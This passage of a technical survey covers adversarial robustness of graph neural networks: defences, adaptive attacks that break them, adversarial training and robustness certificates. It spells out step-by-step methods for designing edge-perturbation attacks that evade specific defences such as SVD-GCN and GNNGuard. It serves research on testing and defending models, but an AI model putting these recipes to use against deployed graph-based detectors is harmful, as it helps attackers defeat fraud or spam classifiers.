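where $c_v$ is the neighbour's distance from the median and $\tau$ is a setting. The "GDC" part first replaces the edges with weights from a random walk that keeps returning to its starting node, and keeps the 64 largest weights for each node.

With $\tau=1$ and equal edge weights, the scores 0.5, 1, 1 and −3 give a soft median of about 0.80, although their mean is negative. Adding a second neighbour scoring −3 does not flip the prediction, but adding a third does, because half of the six scores are then harmful. The method works only when harmful neighbours are both extreme and in the minority.

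GRAND (unrelated to Sharma and colleagues' attack of the same name) changes the training instead of the edges. It randomly sets the features of some nodes to zero and averages what remains over several distances:

$$\bar X = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat A^k\hat X,$$

where $\hat X$ is the feature matrix with those nodes blanked out. An MLP classifies several such versions of the graph, and an extra loss penalises it when its answers differ. The model learns not to depend too much on any one neighbour. At test time, GRAND uses all the features and edges, including any the attacker has added.

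| Defence | Assumption about the attack |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | New edges join nodes with dissimilar features. |
| SVD-GCN | Changes affect mainly the graph's smaller patterns. |
| ProGNN | Changes join dissimilar nodes and make the graph more complex. |
| GNNGuard | New edges join nodes with dissimilar representations. |
| RGCN | Harmful messages have high variance. |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Harmful neighbours are extreme and in the minority. |
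| GRAND | The damage resembles a random loss of information. |

### Attacks designed for each defence

An attacker who knows what a defence assumes can look for edges that violate the assumption. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested how much this helps the attacker. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven, usually the most cited in each category. In the original papers, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard and GRAND were tested only against poisoning, and Jaccard-GCN only against evasion. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested all seven against both.

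The experiments used Cora-ML and Citeseer with five data splits each. For attacks on single nodes, each split had 120 targets, 20 from each of six groups defined by number of neighbours (1, 2, 3, 5, 8–10 and 15–25). The attacker could change up to twice as many edges as the target had. Attacks on the whole test set could change up to 15% of the graph's edges. The researchers tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on the clean graph, so that poor settings would not explain a failure.

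They built each adaptive attack, an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence, in roughly the following way:

1. Work out how the defence treats an added or deleted edge.
2. Try simple attacks, such as edges that fooled a similar model or a brute-force search.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself.
4. If part of the defence blocks or distorts the gradient, replace that part with a smoother approximation during the search.
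5. Adjust the attack's loss and settings.
6. Test the resulting graph on the complete, unmodified defence.

Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to break, because the attacker can ignore edges that the filter would delete. SVD-GCN took about three days.

Mujkanovic and colleagues compared results across budgets by measuring the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of an MLP, since a defender can discard the edges once a GNN does worse than that. These robustness scores were on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under attacks computed on an ordinary GCN, a relative drop that would take a score of 0.50 to 0.30. The average covers both poisoning and evasion, and attacks on single nodes as well as on the whole test set.

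Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and the soft-median approach kept some of their advantage in some settings, but less than their developers had reported. Results also varied by graph. GRAND, for example, did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML. Models that were more accurate on the clean graph also tended to be more robust, so robustness did not require giving up accuracy.

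The successful attacks exploited different weaknesses. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, while the best changes against SVD-GCN were often new links to nodes that already had many.

### Why the low-rank filter failed

SVD-GCN did far worse than the other defences. On Cora-ML, its accuracy fell below 24% when the attacker could change 2% of the edges. It had looked strong because Nettack uses much of its budget on edges that the defence's low-rank approximation removes. An attacker who knows about the approximation can choose edges that survive it.

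Each row of the adjacency matrix can be treated as a point with one coordinate for every node in the graph. Adding an edge from $u$ to $v$ moves $u$'s point along the coordinate for $v$. The approximation projects all the points onto the graph's $r$ leading patterns. On real graphs, each of these patterns usually involves only a few nodes strongly, and an added edge to one of those nodes survives the projection almost unchanged.

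Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how much of a new edge would survive as

$$w_{uv} = \tfrac12\left(P_{uu}+P_{vv}\right),$$

where $P$ is the matrix that performs the projection and $P_{uu}$ lies between 0 and 1. If $P_{uu}$ is 0.9 for a prominent node and 0.1 for an ordinary one, about half of an edge between them survives, but only a tenth of an edge between two ordinary nodes does. The attack multiplies each possible change by this estimate. This also solves a technical problem, since the gradient of the decomposition itself is too unstable to guide a search.

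SVD-GCN probably did worse than no defence because its approximation of the graph weakens genuine links between ordinary nodes but keeps forged links to prominent ones. SVD-GCN's developers had tested an attack designed around their defence, but it did much less damage than the later study's attack, even though it could use fractional edges, which the later study did not allow.

### EvenNet and RUNG

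EvenNet, by Lei and colleagues, ignores all neighbours an odd number of steps away. An MLP first processes each node's features, and the model then combines the results as

$$Z = \left(\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor K/2\rfloor} w_k P^{2k}\right)\mathrm{MLP}(X), \qquad P = D^{-\frac12}AD^{-\frac12},$$

with learned weights $w_k$. This follows the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. With two classes and a homophily of $h$, the chance that a two-step walk ends in the class where it began is about $h^2+(1-h)^2$. It is 68% when $h=0.8$ and also when $h=0.2$, so a model that uses only these neighbours can cope with a graph that changes from mostly friends to mostly enemies.

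On artificial graphs with such a reversal between training and testing, EvenNet's accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 94.6%, while that of GPR-GNN, which uses neighbours at all distances, fell from 95.9% to 53.5%. Real attacks do not always leave two-step relationships intact. On Cora, the gradient-based poisoning attack Metattack created a homophily gap between the training and test graphs of 0.28 for direct neighbours, but only 0.13 for nodes two steps apart. Under another poisoning attack, MinMax, the two gaps were closer, at 0.38 and 0.32. Lei and colleagues did not adapt either attack to EvenNet. An attacker who does can exploit the fact that adding a neighbour also puts that neighbour's own neighbours within two steps of the target.

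RUNG addresses a weakness of the median. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, point out that Soft-Median and several similar methods approximately minimise a node's total distance to its neighbours, while a GCN minimises the squared distances. With squared distances, a neighbour pulls harder the further away it is. With plain distances, every neighbour pulls equally hard, which limits the effect of a single extreme one, but the pulls still add up as the attacker adds more. RUNG uses a penalty that stops growing at a distance of $\gamma$:

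$$\rho(y) = \begin{cases} y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y<\gamma,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The slope of the penalty gives the strength of the pull, shown here for $\gamma=3$:

| Distance to neighbour | Squared distance (GCN) | Plain distance (median) | RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

A neighbour further away than $\gamma$ has no influence, so RUNG in effect deletes the edge. Each layer also mixes in the MLP's original output for the node, so if RUNG cuts off all of a node's neighbours, the prediction falls back on the node's own features.

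Hou and colleagues attacked RUNG and other models directly with PGD. The table shows the percentage of Cora-ML targets classified correctly, and the attack budget is given as a share of each target's degree.

| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 40.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
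| ProGNN | 84.7% | 47.3% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RGCN | 84.6% | 46.0% | 18.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRAND | 84.0% | 47.3% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GNNGuard | 82.7% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 14.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| EvenNet | 83.4% | 64.8% | 56.1% | 29.5% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Soft-Median | 80.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
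| MLP | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

Soft-Median's accuracy fell sharply between budgets of 100% and 150%, where harmful neighbours can start to outnumber genuine ones. RUNG's accuracy barely fell. The flat part of RUNG's penalty explains most of the difference, since the accuracy of a version that used the plain distance instead fell to 14.0% at the largest budget.

RUNG's advantage over an MLP is much smaller. The two were equally accurate at a budget of 50%, and the MLP was slightly ahead at higher budgets. RUNG uses the edges when few of them have changed and mostly avoids harm when many have. At budgets of 100% or more, some of this apparent robustness may also be over-robustness.

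The differences were smaller when the attacker targeted the whole test set. With 5% of the edges changed, RUNG reached 78.9% accuracy, Soft-Median 78.6% and the undefended GCN 75.3%. Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and RGCN scored slightly below the GCN. With 40% of the edges changed, RUNG's accuracy was 65.1%, nearly the same as the MLP's 65.0%.

PGD may not be the strongest attack on RUNG. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that their greedy brute-force search usually did the most damage to single targets. Gradients are also little help with edges that RUNG cuts, because a small change in the weight of such an edge has almost no effect. An attacker might first add neighbours that RUNG keeps, to move the target's representation closer to those of nodes whose edges RUNG would otherwise cut. A search without gradients, such as EvA, would be better at finding such combinations.

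### Why GNNGuard can pass one test and fail another

In the grey-box benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard was the best defence on homophilous graphs, with about 5% of targets misclassified after one edge change. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, GNNGuard was hardly better than an undefended GCN at the smallest budget. The two studies differ in their budgets, their targets and what the attacker knows.

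Ngo and colleagues' attacker computes its edge changes on a surrogate model that has no defence. On a homophilous graph, many of the edges it adds join dissimilar nodes, so GNNGuard removes them. An adaptive attacker would instead search among edges that GNNGuard keeps, or delete genuine edges.

Running an ordinary gradient attack against the defended model does not make the attack adaptive. Ngo and colleagues also tried this with PR-BCD and found little difference, but their benchmark excluded attacks that exploit a defence's particular mechanism. For GNNGuard, such an attack needs two adjustments. Mujkanovic and colleagues moved the similarity cutoff within the calculation so that edges below it still had a gradient. They also raised a small constant that prevents division by near-zero numbers, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$. Both adjustments apply only during the search, and the attacker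 still has to fool the original model.

A low misclassification rate can also mean that a model has stopped using the graph. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, GNNGuard removed every edge from the heterophilous graph Chameleon, so no attack changed any prediction. Zhang and Zitnik had suggested comparing nodes' structural roles instead of their features on heterophilous graphs. GNNGuard can also fail against attacks that aren't adapted to it. When Lei and colleagues used Metattack to poison 20% of the edges of the paper network ACM, GNNGuard reached 62% accuracy, compared with 68% for a GCN and 86% for an MLP.

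A transfer test represents an attacker who does not know which defence is in use, while an adaptive test represents one who has a copy of the system. Many real attackers fall between the two. For example, an attacker who only suspects that a system filters or down-weights dissimilar neighbours can choose similar ones, as Blackknife does.

Attacks designed for one defence often work against another. Mujkanovic and colleagues took the strongest attacks on the whole test set for each model and tried them on all the others. In 15 of 16 cases, the most effective attack against a model was the one designed for it, but many defences were vulnerable to attacks designed for other models, especially ProGNN. For poisoning, the attacks on ProGNN and RGCN together transferred to other models nearly as well as the strongest combination. For evasion, no combination was clearly best.

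The researchers published the edited graphs as a quick first test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on any of them is not robust, but one that passes may still have a weakness that these graphs don't exploit. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs designed against it.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Developers of new defences still do not always test them against adaptive attacks. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, propose a filter that needs no training. It groups the nodes into provisional classes with a clustering algorithm, then measures how hard these classes are to predict from the averaged features of each node's neighbourhood:

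$$\mathrm{GKC} = \frac{2}{N}\,y^\top H^{-1}y.$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes, $y$ contains the provisional classes, and $H$ measures how similar each pair of nodes is after averaging. An edge's score is the absolute change in this value when KCES removes the edge. KCES deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with those that score highest.

After Metattack changed 25% of the edges in Cora, a GCN with KCES reached 83.0% accuracy, close to its 84.0% on the clean graph. An undefended GCN reached 53.1%, and Jaccard-GCN reached 75.3%. In these experiments, the attacker edited the graph before KCES cleaned it, so no attack took the filter into account. For Nettack, Jia and colleagues also chose only targets with more than ten neighbours, which are usually the hardest to attack.

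An adaptive attack on KCES looks feasible, because an attacker who can see the graph and the features can compute the score and avoid high-scoring edges. The theory behind KCES would not rule this out. It gives an upper limit on the model's error after an edge is removed, and this limit *rises* with the edge's score. The case for deleting high-scoring edges therefore depends on the experiments, in which Metattack produced more of them.

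Song and colleagues tested GPromptShield against attacks they call adaptive. But the attacked graphs came from Mujkanovic and colleagues' collection and were designed against SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN, so they are transfer attacks for GPromptShield. Its best version classified between 63% and 66% of nodes correctly on these graphs, usually well ahead of other methods for adapting pretrained GNNs. An attacker who knew GPromptShield could look for edges that its detectors miss, or for nodes to which it applies the wrong correction.

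*RGDM* (2026) comes closer to an adaptive test. This defence uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to add synthetic structure to a graph before another model, SG-GSR, trains on it. In the adaptive version, Metattack edits the graph after this step, with flips equal in number to 25% of the original graph's edges. RGDM still made SG-GSR more robust, so its benefit does not depend on running after the attack. However, the attacker did not try to manipulate the diffusion model. The test also concerns poisoning, so it does not show how well RGDM would protect an already trained model.

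| Defence | Attack computed against this defence? |
|---|---|
| KCES | no |
| GPromptShield | no, against four other defences |
| RGDM | partly, against the graph it produces |

*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) tested four defences for graph foundation models, which are pretrained models meant to work on many different graphs. None of the four held up against adaptive attacks. Standardising the representations worked best against an attacker who ignored the defence, but an attacker who included this step in the gradient calculation recovered the full effect of the attack. In one case, a defence blocked one route, but the attacker switched to another and succeeded more often than without any defence. These attacks target the representation that a model shares across graphs, so they are only indirect evidence about edge filters.

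Detecting attacked inputs worked better than trying to correct them. For the model GFT, a detector kept an AUC of about 0.87 even when the attacker tried to make the inputs look normal. For another model, GraphAny, the attacker could bring the detector close to chance, but doing so cut the attack's success rate from 37% to 12%. A detector can help when a person can review flagged cases, but a system that must classify every node automatically still needs reliable predictions.

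## Does training on attacked graphs make a model robust?

Filters and similar defences assume that forged edges look a certain way, so an attacker who knows the assumption can evade them. Adversarial training, which needs no such assumption, attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answers on the attacked graphs. Early results for GNNs were weak and partly misleading, but later experiments show large gains for models that can change how they use a node's neighbours.

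### One round of training

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the clean graph $G$. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst graph that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\right).$$

The sum runs over the $m$ labelled nodes, and $\mathcal B(G)$ contains every graph within the attacker's budget. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Gosch and colleagues alternate between attacking the model and updating it:

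1. Train normally for ten rounds.
2. Attack the current model with 20 steps of PR-BCD or LR-BCD, usually with a budget of 20% of the edges.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked graph and update the model's parameters once to reduce it.
4. Attack the validation nodes in the same way, and save the model if its loss on them is the lowest so far.
5. Go back to the clean graph and repeat from step 2, for at most 3,000 rounds.

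The attack has to start afresh each time because an update can make old attack edges harmless and expose new weak points.

Each round of training on attacked graphs takes about 40 more forward and backward passes than a round of ordinary training. On ogbn-arxiv, a round with LR-BCD takes about ten seconds and less than 20 GB of memory, so 3,000 rounds would take about eight hours. The same training with PGD would need several terabytes of memory.

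### How early tests misled

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) adapted PGD to graphs, used the attack for adversarial training and reported more robust models. Gosch and colleagues found that most of this gain came from another part of the method, self-training, in which a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on these "pseudo-labels" as well as the real ones. On Cora, self-training alone gave a GCN most of the improvement. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and without self-training it could even make the GCN less robust.

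The tests were also transductive, so the clean graph was available during training. Gosch and colleagues show that this allows a trivial but perfect defence, in which the developer stores the clean graph and uses it at test time in place of whatever graph arrives. The attacker's changes never reach the model, so its accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy. No model can do better under attack than on the clean graph, because the attacker can always leave the graph unchanged. So if the model has the lowest possible clean error, using the stored graph solves the min-max problem exactly, even though the model has not learned to resist attacks.

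A model can learn a similar shortcut on its own during training. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, a more flexible model than a GCN, against an attacker who could make as many changes as Cora has edges. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after a PGD attack using the full budget. The pseudo-labels for the test nodes came from the clean graph, so GPRGNN could memorise which features went with which pseudo-label and ignore the edges. A GCN cannot ignore the edges, and its accuracy fell quickly after the same training.

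The inductive setup removes this shortcut by leaving the validation and test nodes out of the training graph. On most graphs, Gosch and colleagues used 20 labelled nodes per class for training, another 20 per class for validation and 10% of all nodes for testing. The remaining nodes stayed in the training graph without labels. A model that stores the training graph therefore has neither the test nodes nor pseudo-labels for them. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that a model could still memorise the edges between training nodes and undo changes to them. This is one reason EvA requires new edges to touch a node under attack.

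### Learning how much weight to give each hop

GPRGNN first uses an MLP to give each node a list of class scores, $H$. It then combines the results of averaging these scores over the graph zero, one, two or more times:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^k H\right).$$

The weight $\gamma_0$ applies to the node's own scores, and $\gamma_k$ to the scores after $k$ rounds of averaging. Gosch and colleagues used up to ten rounds. The model is an MLP when $\gamma_0=1$ and all other weights are zero. APPNP has the same form but uses fixed weights. GPRGNN learns the weights during training, which is called learnable graph diffusion.

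A larger $\gamma_0$ makes added neighbours count for less. In the earlier averaging example, an attacker needed seven harmful neighbours instead of three when the node's own score had half of the total weight. GPRGNN can learn a similar balance from the attacks used in training. However, all nodes share the same $\gamma$ values, so the model cannot give less weight to only the attacked neighbourhoods.

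GPRGNN's learned weights depended on the attack used in training. After training with PR-BCD, which has no limit per node, only $\gamma_0$, $\gamma_2$ and, to a lesser extent, $\gamma_4$ were large. The weights for odd distances were close to zero, much as in EvenNet, which excludes them by design. Gosch and colleagues interpret the even weights as mainly carrying the node's own information, which travels to its neighbours and back in two steps. On a small social network, a model trained this way made almost no use of the edges.

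Ignoring a node's neighbours is a reasonable response to an attacker who can replace them all, but it gives up the advantage of using a graph and can make the model over-robust. LR-BCD limits the changes at each node, which left more reliable information in the training graphs, and models trained with it continued to use information from neighbouring nodes.

### Accuracy under attack

The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML after PR-BCD has changed 25% of the edges. The last column shows results for self-training combined with adversarial training on PR-BCD. All tests use the inductive setup, and the attacker has full access to each model.

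| Model | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.0% | 44.3% | 44.7% |
| APPNP | 42.3% | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| GAT | 33.1% | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| GPRGNN | 46.6% | 54.9% | 69.0% |

Adversarial training raised the accuracy of GCN and APPNP, which use fixed rules for combining neighbours, by less than one percentage point. It raised the accuracy of GAT by 15 points and GPRGNN by 14; both learn how to combine neighbours. Soft-Median-GDC, the strongest earlier defence in this comparison, reached 55.4%, about the same as GPRGNN with self-training alone.

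The improvement also appeared on other graphs. The next table compares ordinary GPRGNN with a version that used self-training and adversarial training on LR-BCD attacks. "Attacked" means LR-BCD changed 25% of the edges. WikiCS is a graph of Wikipedia articles.

| Graph | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 83.5% | 57.0% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
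| Citeseer | 74.2% | 50.8% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| Pubmed | 78.8% | 54.0% | 80.5% | 74.7% |
| WikiCS | 72.8% | 49.7% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| Squirrel | 40.0% | 28.4% | 37.8% | 33.8% |

Squirrel was the only dataset where clean accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. In a separate comparison on Citeseer with the same attack and budget, the adversarially trained GPRGNN reached 64.6% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for GRAND, which randomly blanks out features, and 57.1% for Soft-Median-GDC.

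In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, Lee and Park (2025) found a similar pattern on Cora. Under a PR-BCD attack with a 25% budget, adversarial training lowered a self-trained GCN's accuracy from 52.7% to 51.7% but raised GPRGNN's from 51.8% to 61.1%. GPRGNN's clean accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.5%.

Results on the much larger ogbn-arxiv were mixed. Training GPRGNN on LR-BCD with a 5% budget raised its accuracy under a 10% LR-BCD attack only from 52.3% to 53.5%. Under a 10% PR-BCD attack, the same training lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 48.4%, and training on PR-BCD instead lowered it to 44.4%. Gosch and colleagues got a better result with a 10% training budget, after which LR-BCD needed twice as many changes to push GPRGNN's accuracy below an MLP's. They suggest that the graph's different structure explains the weaker results.

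### Attacks the model has not trained on

A defence is of little use if it stops only the attack used in training. On Citeseer, Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN models on one of two block attacks, LR-BCD or PR-BCD, and tested them against the other. With 25% of the edges changed, accuracy under PR-BCD was 60.9% for the model trained on LR-BCD, 64.3% for the model trained on PR-BCD and 45.9% for ordinary GPRGNN. Training on PR-BCD also raised accuracy under PGD from 57.6% to 64.8%.

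These three attacks all follow gradients, so a model that resists one might also resist the others. EvA, which uses no gradients, is a harder test. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran it on GPRGNN models with and without adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML with a 10% budget.

| Attack | Ordinary GPRGNN | GPRGNN trained on LR-BCD |
|---|---|---|
| LR-BCD | 62.6% | 71.3% |
| PR-BCD | 57.9% | 66.9% |
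| EvA | 42.2% | 56.6% |

Training on LR-BCD raised the model's accuracy under EvA by 14 percentage points, more than under either gradient attack, so the benefit extended beyond the attack used in training. But the model was still about ten points less accurate under EvA than under PR-BCD, so tests with PR-BCD alone overstate its robustness. At a 20% budget, its accuracy under EvA was 50.0%, compared with 34.5% for the ordinary model. The comparison doesn't include a model with self-training alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from training on attacked graphs.

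Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that the extra robustness from training on EvA's own attacks was "not significant". When EvA changed 5% of the edges, a GCN trained on EvA scored 57.9%, compared with 56.3% after training on LR-BCD and 53.0% after ordinary training. GPRGNN scored slightly lower after training on EvA (60.9%) than after training on LR-BCD (63.4%). Differences this small are within the variation between data splits.

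A stronger attack therefore does not necessarily produce better training examples. It can also need far more computation, as EvA's full search would if it were run before each update in place of LR-BCD's 20 gradient steps.

Gosch and colleagues test only edge changes and leave node injection and feature changes to future work. Their results therefore do not show how an adversarially trained model would perform against injected neighbours whose features the attacker has optimised.

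### Repairing the graph with a separate model

Lee and Park argue that adversarial training forces one model to do two conflicting jobs. They split its loss into two parts:

$$\lambda\cdot(\text{loss on unaffected nodes}) + (1-\lambda)\cdot(\text{worst-case loss on affected nodes}).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of nodes with no changes close enough to affect them. A larger training budget lowers $\lambda$ and gives more weight to attacked neighbourhoods. If the attacker has rewired a node so heavily that its old label no longer fits, the second part trains the model on a wrong label. Developers therefore tend to keep training budgets small, which leaves models exposed to larger attacks.

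Accuracy and robustness need not conflict as long as the attack doesn't change a node's correct label. But the usual training loss keeps the original label after every attack, whether or not it is still correct.

Lee and Park instead leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model, GPR-GAE, to repair the graph before classification. During training, they add random edges equal to 150% of the original number, hide 20% of the resulting edges and give the rest random weights. GPR-GAE learns to tell the original edges from the added ones without using node labels. At test time, it adjusts the edge weights up to five times and passes the weighted graph to an ordinary GNN.

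On Cora, with PR-BCD changing 50% of the edges, an ordinary GPRGNN with this purifier reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for an adversarially trained GPRGNN. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 81.6% compared with 79.5%. The attacker had full access to both the purifier and the classifier, a stricter test than most graph-cleaning methods have faced. However, the attacks in this comparison all use gradients. EvA, which searches without gradients, lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models much further, so it would be valuable to test the purifier against that kind of search too.

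### Other models and training methods

Adversarial training also works on graph transformers, in which a node can draw on any node in the graph, not only its neighbours. Many of these models use quantities such as shortest-path distances, which jump when an edge is added or removed and so give an attacker no useful gradient. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, replaced these parts with smooth approximations during the attack. In fake-news detection on retweet graphs, injecting nodes by changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. Training on these attacks made graph transformers substantially more robust, and the gains could be significantly larger than for ordinary GNNs. As with GPRGNN, the more flexible model benefited more.

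Other researchers have changed the training method. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) reports higher accuracy on clean and attacked graphs for GCN, APPNP and GPRGNN. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proposes altering the hidden representations at every layer during training, instead of the edges or features.

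Training on deliberately difficult graphs does not always make a model more robust. In contrastive learning, a model learns, without labels, to give similar representations to altered versions of the same graph. One such method, AD-GCL, chooses its alterations adversarially. Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*, tested it on classifying whole graphs, using attacks with full access to the model. When the attacker could change 5% of the edges, AD-GCL's accuracy on the dataset PROTEINS fell from 73.7% to 26.3%, while a GCN's fell from 74.0% to 68.0%. AD-GCL was also less robust than the GCN on a second dataset, NCI1, but more robust on a third, DD. Its alterations cannot target the final classifier's mistakes, because that classifier is trained only after contrastive learning ends.

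## Can a prediction be proved safe against every edge change within a budget?

Testing a model with attacks can show that it is vulnerable but never that it is safe, because a stronger attack may succeed where the others failed. A robustness certificate is a proof that no edge change within a stated budget alters a given prediction. If $\mathcal B(G)$ contains every graph an attacker could produce from $G$, a certificate for node $v$ proves that

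$$f(\tilde G)_v = f(G)_v \quad\text{for every } \tilde G\in\mathcal B(G).$$

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's true robustness, and certificates typically give a lower bound, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out. Suppose the best known attack needs five flips to change a prediction, and a certificate proves that two or fewer cannot change it. The smallest number of flips that works is then three, four or five. Better attacks and better certificates narrow this range from opposite ends, and an exact method reduces it to one number. A node that an inexact method fails to certify may still be safe.

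A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers also report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. An MLP ignores edges, so its predictions are certified against every possible edge change. Enough new edges may change a node's correct class, so a certificate for a large budget can also guarantee over-robustness, meaning that the prediction stays the same when it should change.

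*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first certificates for GNNs, which covered changes to node features but not to edges. Later methods certify predictions against edge changes in three main ways: analysing a model with a simple mathematical form, voting over random versions of the graph, and searching all possible changes with a solver.

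### Following a random walker

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) certifies a model closely related to APPNP. Like APPNP, the model averages feature-based scores over the graph, with weights from personalised PageRank. These weights describe a random walk that starts at the target node. At each step, the walker follows a random edge with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to the target. The weight of node $u$, written $\pi_u$, is the share of time the walker spends there.

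If $h_{u,c}$ is the score of node $u$ for class $c$, the target's margin between its class $y$ and another class $c$ is

$$m_{y,c}=\sum_u \pi_u\,(h_{u,y}-h_{u,c}).$$

Edge changes affect only where the walker goes, not the scores $h$. The attacker's task is therefore to steer the walker towards nodes that favour class $c$. This is a standard planning problem, in which the walker collects a reward of $h_{u,c}-h_{u,y}$ at each node. The algorithm works as follows:

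1. Start with any set of allowed edge changes.
2. Calculate the expected reward of a walk from each node.
3. At each node, choose the changes that would increase the reward most, up to that node's limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the choices stay the same.

Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that this method finds the worst possible graph when the budget limits only the changes at each node. A positive margin on that graph therefore proves that the node is safe, and a negative margin means that the graph is a successful attack. The same graph is the worst for every target with the same predicted class and the same rival class, so 42 runs cover all nodes in Cora-ML, one for each ordered pair of its seven classes. With 10,000 edges open to change, a run took a few seconds.

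Limiting the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, so the method solves an easier version with a looser budget. This gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin. A positive bound still proves that the prediction is safe, but a negative one doesn't show whether it is safe or not. The main experiments with a total budget allowed only edge deletions.

In the experiments, each node's limit was its degree minus 11 plus an attack strength $s$, or zero if this was negative. At $s=6$, the attacker therefore could not change any outgoing edges at a node with five or fewer. This makes weak attacks look less dangerous than they would under an equal budget for every node, because low-degree nodes are usually the easiest to attack. The attacker also could not delete certain edges, which kept the graph connected.

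More nodes had certificates against deletions alone than against additions and deletions together. Lowering $\alpha$ made the model more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. Robustness improves because the walker returns to the target more often. For example, if the target has two neighbours that link only back to it, the walker spends 54% of its time at the target when $\alpha=0.85$ and 67% when $\alpha=0.5$.

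The worst-case margin can also be included in the training loss. On Citeseer, this increased the share of certified nodes by around 13% at the budget used in training and raised the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 0.70 to 0.72. The certificate also covers label propagation, but not a GCN, because a GCN applies a ReLU between rounds of averaging and the simple formula for the margin no longer holds.

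### Voting over random graphs

Randomised smoothing works with any GNN because it uses only the model's outputs. It creates many random versions of the graph, classifies the target in each, and takes the majority vote. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed model, not to the original GNN.

Earlier smoothing methods for binary data flipped every entry with the same probability, which adds too many random edges to a sparse graph. On Cora-ML, flipping each entry with a probability of 1% adds about 28 random edges per node, compared with an average of six real ones. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, instead use one probability, $p_-$, for deleting existing edges and a much smaller one, $p_+$, for adding new ones.

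Suppose $p_-=40\%$ and $p_+=0.1\%$, and the model chooses class A in 90% of the random graphs. An attacker then deletes one edge. This edge was present in 60% of the random graphs before the attack, but afterwards it is present in only the 0.1% where the random changes restore it.

The attack changes how often the edge appears, but the model still gives the same answer on any particular random graph. In the worst case, the model chose A in every graph with the edge, which accounts for 60 of the 90 percentage points. The other 30 points must come from the 40% of graphs without the edge, so the model chooses A in three quarters of those. After the attack, A's share is therefore at least

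$$0.001\times1+0.999\times0.75\approx0.75.$$

This is more than half, so A still wins. The calculation holds for any edge, so the prediction is safe against every single deletion.

If the attacker adds an edge instead, the same vote gives no guarantee. The new edge was present in only 0.1% of the random graphs before the attack but is present in 60% afterwards, so the original vote provides almost no evidence of how the model behaves when the edge is there. In the worst case, the model never predicts A in those graphs, and A's share falls to about $0.4\times0.90=36\%$.

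The table shows the share of votes that the winning class needs for a certificate, calculated in the same way.

| Changes to certify | $p_-=40\%$ | $p_-=80\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| One deletion | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Three deletions | 96.8% | 74.3% |
| One addition | 99.92% | 62.4% |
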